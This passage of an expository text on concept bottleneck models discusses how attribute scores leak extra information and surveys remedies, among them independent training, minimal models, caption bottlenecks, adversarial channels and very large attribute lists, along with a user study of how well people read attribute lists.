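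Rounding only partly solves the problem. In the experiment with random attributes, 100 yes-or-no values still gave 78% accuracy on an unrelated task, because a long enough list of attributes describes an image in detail, whatever the attributes are.

Independent training is another partial remedy, because f is not trained on the predicted scores and so cannot learn to exploit them. In the tests with a single attribute, independently trained models did about as well as the true attribute allowed. On birds, their error was about 4 percentage points higher than with joint training. Part of that difference is probably leakage of information the attribute names don't cover, but joint training may also improve the attributes themselves.

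*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that ordinary training requires each score to contain information about its attribute but doesn't stop it from containing other information. It proposes "minimal" models with an additional part that tries to predict each score from the true attribute alone, and training keeps the score close to that prediction. In the speed-limit example, both signs are red, so the best prediction would be the same for both, and the difference between their scores of 0.98 and 0.93 would count as an error.

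In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the attribute scores with text. The model describes the image in ordinary language, and a text classifier predicts the class from that description. They report accuracy competitive with other methods on both broad and fine-grained classes, without a fixed attribute list. Using text prevents the model from passing extra information to the classifier through the decimals of a score. But a caption can still mention things that merely tend to accompany a class, or come close to naming it, so a reader would have to judge whether the description gives a reason for the prediction or only restates it.

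Language models raise the same problems on a larger scale. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy, because no list of attributes covers everything a text contains. One remedy it describes is to add a second, unnamed channel beside the attributes and train it against an opposing model, which is trained to detect attribute information in the channel. The aim is for the channel to carry only what the attributes can't express. Elazar and colleagues avoided this kind of training, partly because an earlier study had found that it doesn't remove all of the information.

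*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using a very long list of attributes. Its model, Steerling, has over 100,000, and its developers aim for millions. A longer list leaves less unexplained, but a layer with more attributes than features can pass on everything the features contain, even if the attributes are named wrongly. Each name therefore has to be tested separately, for example by changing that attribute and seeing how the output changes.

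People also can't read such a list in full. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to find attributes in photographs, the workers recognised 72% of the attributes present when given a list of 8, and 57% when given a list of 32. With 8 attributes, workers predicted the model's choice among four classes 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. Any explanation from a model like Steerling must therefore select a few attributes, and may leave out more than it shows.
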